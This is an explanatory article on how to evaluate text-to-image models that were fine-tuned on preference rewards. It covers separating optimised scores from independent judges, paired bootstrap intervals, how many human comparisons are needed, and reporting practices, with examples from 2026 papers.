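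Papers that train without any reward often report the same few preference scores. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains fast generators to imitate slower ones. Its main table reports PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, two quality scores and an average win rate on the 200 DrawBench prompts. For SD3.5-M, PickScore rose from 22.49 to 22.51, which by its formula means a 50.5 percent chance of winning a comparison. The average win rate was 59.5 percent, which makes the same gain look much larger. The table also multiplies ImageReward and HPSv2 by 100, so a score that other papers would print as 0.98 appears as 97.82.

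That training used no reward, but the scores may still have influenced the result. The researchers recommend 0.3 for their method's main setting because it did best on the same scores and prompts. If they chose it from that comparison, they used the scores to tune the method.

Some papers now explicitly separate the metrics used for training from those used for testing. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on text accuracy and reserves GenEval, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward for testing. Its human comparison is weaker, because the only annotator was one of the paper's authors, who might have recognised the new method's images.

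Laboratories often add blind votes from a public leaderboard. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image model on rewards for prompt match, beauty and portraits, all from fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models. The model's overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench rose from 55.23 to 57.84. The judge that gives this score is Q-Judger, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B (*Qwen-Image-Bench*, 2026), so it may share errors with the rewards. The rise in the model's Arena rating from 1115 to 1193 is better evidence, and corresponds to winning about 61 percent of votes against its earlier version.

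The company behind the Arena leaderboard has published a more detailed post-training report, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They trained FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on two kinds of reward. The preference reward came from a network trained on about five million Arena votes or, in a second version, from PickScore. The rubric rewards came from yes/no questions written for each prompt, which Qwen3.6-27B answered from the image. One list of questions checks that the image contains everything requested. Another, used only when the prompt calls for a strict reading, penalises unrequested additions.

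For every run, the team had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare five checkpoints with the original model on 1,000 prompts, and reported the best result. The final version with the Arena reward won 66.0 percent of these comparisons. Its win rate was 57.2 percent when judged by GPT-5.4, which was not used to choose the checkpoints. If the five checkpoints were equally good, picking the highest score would add only about 1.4 points, so most of the 8.8-point gap probably comes from differences in how the two models judge images. With PickScore as the preference reward, the two judges gave nearly equal win rates, 62.6 and 62.3 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was not fully independent in either version, because it had filtered the training prompts and other Gemini models had written the rubric questions.

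In blind votes on the leaderboard, the version trained with the Arena reward rated 69 Elo points above the original, which implies that it would win about 60 percent of votes between the two. The margins of error on both ratings make the range roughly 57 to 62 percent. The voters saw different prompts from Gemini, so this result doesn't disprove Gemini's 66.0 percent, but it is a better guide to what Arena's users think. It is a weaker guide to how well the images match their prompts, because the reward was trained on earlier votes from the same site and could reproduce the voters' taste for attractive pictures.

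### A worked example: listing the scores that took part

In this invented example, a team has fine-tuned an image model on PickScore and wants to know whether the tuned model is better than the original.

The team begins with a list of every score that influenced the tuned model:

- Training: PickScore was the reward.
- Data filtering: an aesthetic predictor removed prompts that had produced ugly pictures.
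- Checkpoint choice: HPSv2 picked one of ten saved versions.
- Guidance setting: CLIPScore picked one of five guidance scales.
- Best-of-N selection: none.

The team therefore cannot use PickScore, the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 or CLIPScore as judges. It can still report their scores in a separate table, as a record of what it optimised.

A metric used to evaluate a model may also have been used to filter its training data, and this overlap is easy to overlook. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked human-labelled image pairs by PickScore, trained on the top 5,000 and used PickScore as one of their main evaluation metrics. They repeated the main comparison with 5,000 randomly drawn pairs and their method kept its advantage, so the filter is unlikely to explain the gain. The overlap is also less serious than it looks because the rival methods used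 the same filtered pairs.

### Choosing the judges

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* measures prompt match on the 800 prompts of GenEval 2, scoring the images with Soft-TIFA and Qwen3-VL-8B. No Qwen model was used in the training. If one had been, switching to InternVL3.5-8B might not have made the judge independent, because, as the paper notes, its language model is also a Qwen3 model.

To measure preference, the team needs a judge with different training data and a different backbone from PickScore and HPSv2, which were both fine-tuned from CLIP. ImageReward qualifies but does poorly on images from recent generators, so the team reports it as a second opinion and relies mainly on Gemini 3 Flash, which takes both images as input at once. A cheaper model would not be worth the savings. In the tests by *AutoRubric-T2I*, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 59.4 percent of the MMRB2 pairs, about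 11 points less than Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini judges each pair twice, with the images in opposite order, and if its answers conflict, each text-to-image model gets half a win.

The team tests these judges on its own images before relying on them. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) checked its judge against GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 and reported intervals for the agreement. Human labels are a better standard, because models can share mistakes. For the Arena-T2I Hard paper, Ban and colleagues collected 1,899 human votes comparing their main model with six others. In each of the six match-ups, Gemini 3 Flash favoured the same model as the human voters.

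To measure diversity, the team generates eight images per prompt and averages the DreamSim distances between those that match the prompt. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, even the correct images became more alike after training on GenEval's detector. The trained model's 32 images for one prompt amounted to about 3.1 clearly different pictures, compared with 4.3 for the original model.

The team measures the distance between image sets by generating one image for each of 30,000 COCO captions and computing a Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features and second-order VALE, to limit the sample-size bias. If the team could generate only 1,000 images, it would leave this measure out or report KID with its spread across samples.

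Gemini and the human raters evaluate images for a separate set of 800 prompts from real users, again with eight images per prompt. In total, the two models generate 85,600 images. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* measured 1.75 seconds per image for SD3.5-M on one A100 processor. At that speed, generating all the images takes about 42 hours, including 29 hours for the 60,000 images used for the Fréchet distance.

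To rule out selective reporting, a team writes down its judges, prompts, settings and primary test before generating anything. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* had a time-stamped plan of this kind with a single primary test, and it labels later analyses as exploratory.

### Paired differences and intervals

Both models should receive the same prompts and, where possible, the same starting noise. For each prompt, the team averages each model's scores over the eight images, then subtracts the original model's average from the tuned model's. Four invented prompts show why this helps.

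| Prompt | Original's ImageReward | Tuned model's ImageReward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.65 | −0.25 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 2.15 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.85 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 2.65 | +0.20 |

The average difference is 0.35. Scores vary by about three points from prompt to prompt, but the differences vary by only 0.3. Treating the columns as unrelated samples gives a standard error of about 0.96, while calculating it from the differences gives 0.06.

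Pairing helps less in practice, but it can change the conclusion. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* compared one image from the model trained on GenEval's detector with the best of 16 from the original model, as picked by a vision-language model. On 398 prompts, people judged 75.9 percent of the trained model's images correct and 70.4 percent of the picked ones. The verdicts differed on 96 prompts; the trained model won 59 and the picked images won 37. The paired interval for the trained model's 5.5-point lead runs from 0.8 to 10.3 points. Without pairing, the margin of error would be about 6.1 points, and the interval would include zero.

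The team computes an interval by resampling prompts, a procedure called the bootstrap. A program draws 800 values at random from the 800 per-prompt differences, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. The program must draw whole prompts rather than individual images, because eight images of one difficult prompt tend to fail together, and counting them as separate cases would make the interval too narrow.

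Extra images per prompt help only up to a point. If the true difference between the models has variance P across prompts, and random noise adds variance S to one prompt's measured difference, the average over n prompts with k images each has variance

(P + S/k) / n.

With P = 1 and S = 4, going from one image per prompt to eight reduces the variance from 5/n to 1.5/n. Further images can't reduce it below 1/n, so adding prompts then helps more.

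Repeated sampling from one finished model doesn't show how a second training run would turn out. Pham and colleagues averaged results over 15 random seeds, and their PickScores varied by less than 0.02. The Arena report gives results from a single seed because of the cost. If the invented team wants to claim that fine-tuning on PickScore works in general, it should train several times.

### How many human comparisons

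In the human test, raters see one image from each model, without the models' names and with the sides assigned at random. To tell a true win rate p from 50 percent, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a win rate of 55 percent (p = 0.55) takes about n = 780 comparisons, while 60 percent takes about 190 and 52 percent about 4,900.

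The original plan in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* was to run a human check on 80 prompts. In that check, the picked images were 1.3 points behind, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 points ahead. The gap was clear only in the larger checks, which used all 398 prompts.

Ties increase the number of comparisons required because they don't favour either model. When Pham and colleagues had people judge around 800 pairs, nearly half the answers about prompt match were ties. Among the rest, the new method won 53.4 percent, with an interval from 49.0 to 57.8, which includes the 50 percent expected by chance. On general preference it won 54.1 percent, with an interval from 50.4 to 57.7, which is just above 50 percent.

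Several votes on the same pair also provide less information than the same number of votes on different pairs. With m votes per pair and a correlation of r between them, each pair counts as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent votes. Three votes with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5, so 600 votes on 200 prompts count as about 300. *EPIC* handled this well when it compared its method with four others, using three ratings per image pair. It counted the net winner on each of 200 prompts, tested those outcomes and corrected for making four comparisons. *Alchemist* (2025) also reduced three ratings to one outcome per pair, by majority vote.

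Extra raters are more useful for checking whether the instructions are clear. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that reliability stabilized with four to five annotators and about 30 prompts per skill. That is enough to compare annotation methods, but 30 prompts are far too few to distinguish two similar models.

For each of 800 pairs, the hypothetical team collects one vote on overall preference and another on prompt match. It budgets for more pairs if a pilot shows many ties. The raters don't work for the team. The team includes a few pairs with an obvious answer to check whether the raters are paying attention.

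### Four possible results

The table gives four invented results for the automatic scores. Each result is the change from the original model to the tuned model, with a 95 percent margin of error.

| Measure | All scores rise | Only the training score rises | Outside scores fall | Outside judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Soft-TIFA, points | +3 ± 2 | 0 ± 2 | −5 ± 2 | −4 ± 2 |
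| ImageReward | +0.15 ± 0.05 | +0.01 ± 0.05 | −0.12 ± 0.05 | +0.10 ± 0.05 |
| Gemini's win rate for the tuned model | 58 ± 3% | 50 ± 3% | 43 ± 3% | 57 ± 3% |

**If all scores rise**, the tuned model probably makes better images for prompts like these. The human win rate should be the headline figure, because the automatic scores have no common unit and may favor the same kinds of images. The team also checks diversity, which can collapse while every preference score improves, and then tries prompts from another source. When Ban and colleagues tried 791 outside prompts, the final model's win rate was 60.1 percent instead of 66.0, perhaps because those prompts were simpler.

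**Only the training score rises.** The optimisation worked, but there is no evidence that the images improved. The interval for the win rate extends to 53 percent, so the team can rule out a large gain but not a small one. The team should check that its judges can detect the improvement it hoped for, then collect more prompts or change the reward. The outcome also depends on the starting model. In the Arena-T2I Hard paper, SD3.5-M trained on PickScore alone had a win rate of 52.2 percent over its original, while FLUX.1-dev trained the same way had 60.8 percent.

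If PickScore rises but the outside scores fall, the training has probably damaged the model. The team should look at the losing images and identify their faults. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best early checkpoint and found two recurring faults, garbled text that nobody had requested and photographic realism where the prompt asked for another style. They trained again with detectors that cancelled any positive preference reward for an image with either fault. The resulting model won 63.5 percent of the comparisons judged by Gemini, compared with 52.6 percent for a model trained with a separate reward for avoiding the faults.

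The invented team could also go back to an earlier checkpoint or add a drift penalty. If it uses Gemini or Soft-TIFA to choose the checkpoint, that score also counts as an optimised score, and the final comparison needs a new judge and new prompts.

**Outside judges disagree.** In the last column, people may prefer the tuned model's pictures even though the pictures match the prompts less well. The two questions put to human raters can test this. If the tuned model wins 55 percent of votes on preference and 45 percent on prompt match, both judges' results were correct, and the team should report a trade-off instead of an overall winner.

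Judges that measure the same quality can disagree too, and then at least one is wrong. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* compared a trained model's images with images chosen by a picker. On the images that people judged, the trained model was 10.8 points ahead according to a detector, 0.5 points behind according to a vision-language judge, and 5.5 points ahead according to people. The detector was similar to the one used in training, and it accepted 90 percent of the trained model's correct images but only 79 percent of the correct picked images. The vision-language judge was similar to the picker, and it accepted 35 percent of the wrong picked images but only 19 percent of the trained model's wrong images. Averaging the two judges' results would have come close to the human result here, but only because their opposite errors happened to be similar in size. It is safer to have people label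 the disputed images.

### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret or repeat a comparison:

- **Scores.** Give the version, backbone and scale of each score, such as whether PickScore is near 22 or 0.22. For a vision-language judge, add the exact model, the wording of the question and the decoding settings, as *Qwen-Image-Bench* does.
- **Optimised scores.** List each score that took part in training, data filtering, checkpoint choice, tuning or best-of-N selection, and what it did.
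- **Prompts.** State their source and number, and whether a language model rewrote them. In the Arena report, Gemini 3.5 Flash expanded every prompt before generation, but the judge saw the user's original words.
- **Sampling settings.** Give the resolution, number of steps, guidance scale and seeds for both models.
- **Sample sizes.** Give the number of prompts, images per prompt and training runs, with an interval for each difference.
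- **Reference set.** For FID and similar distances, name the real images, their number, the network file, the resizing method and the estimator.
- **Human test.** Give the number of raters and comparisons, the instructions, the handling of ties and any connection between raters and authors. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) reviewed earlier image papers and found that several, including GLIDE's, left out the number of raters. A reporting template by Otani and colleagues has existed since 2023, though *SCOOTER* (2025) points out that it doesn't cover attention checks.
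- **Leaderboard ratings.** Give the date and the exact model version. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists a rating of 1168 as of April 22, while the later report gives 1115 for Qwen-Image-2.0 before reinforcement learning. The two figures may refer to different versions, or the ratings may have shifted.
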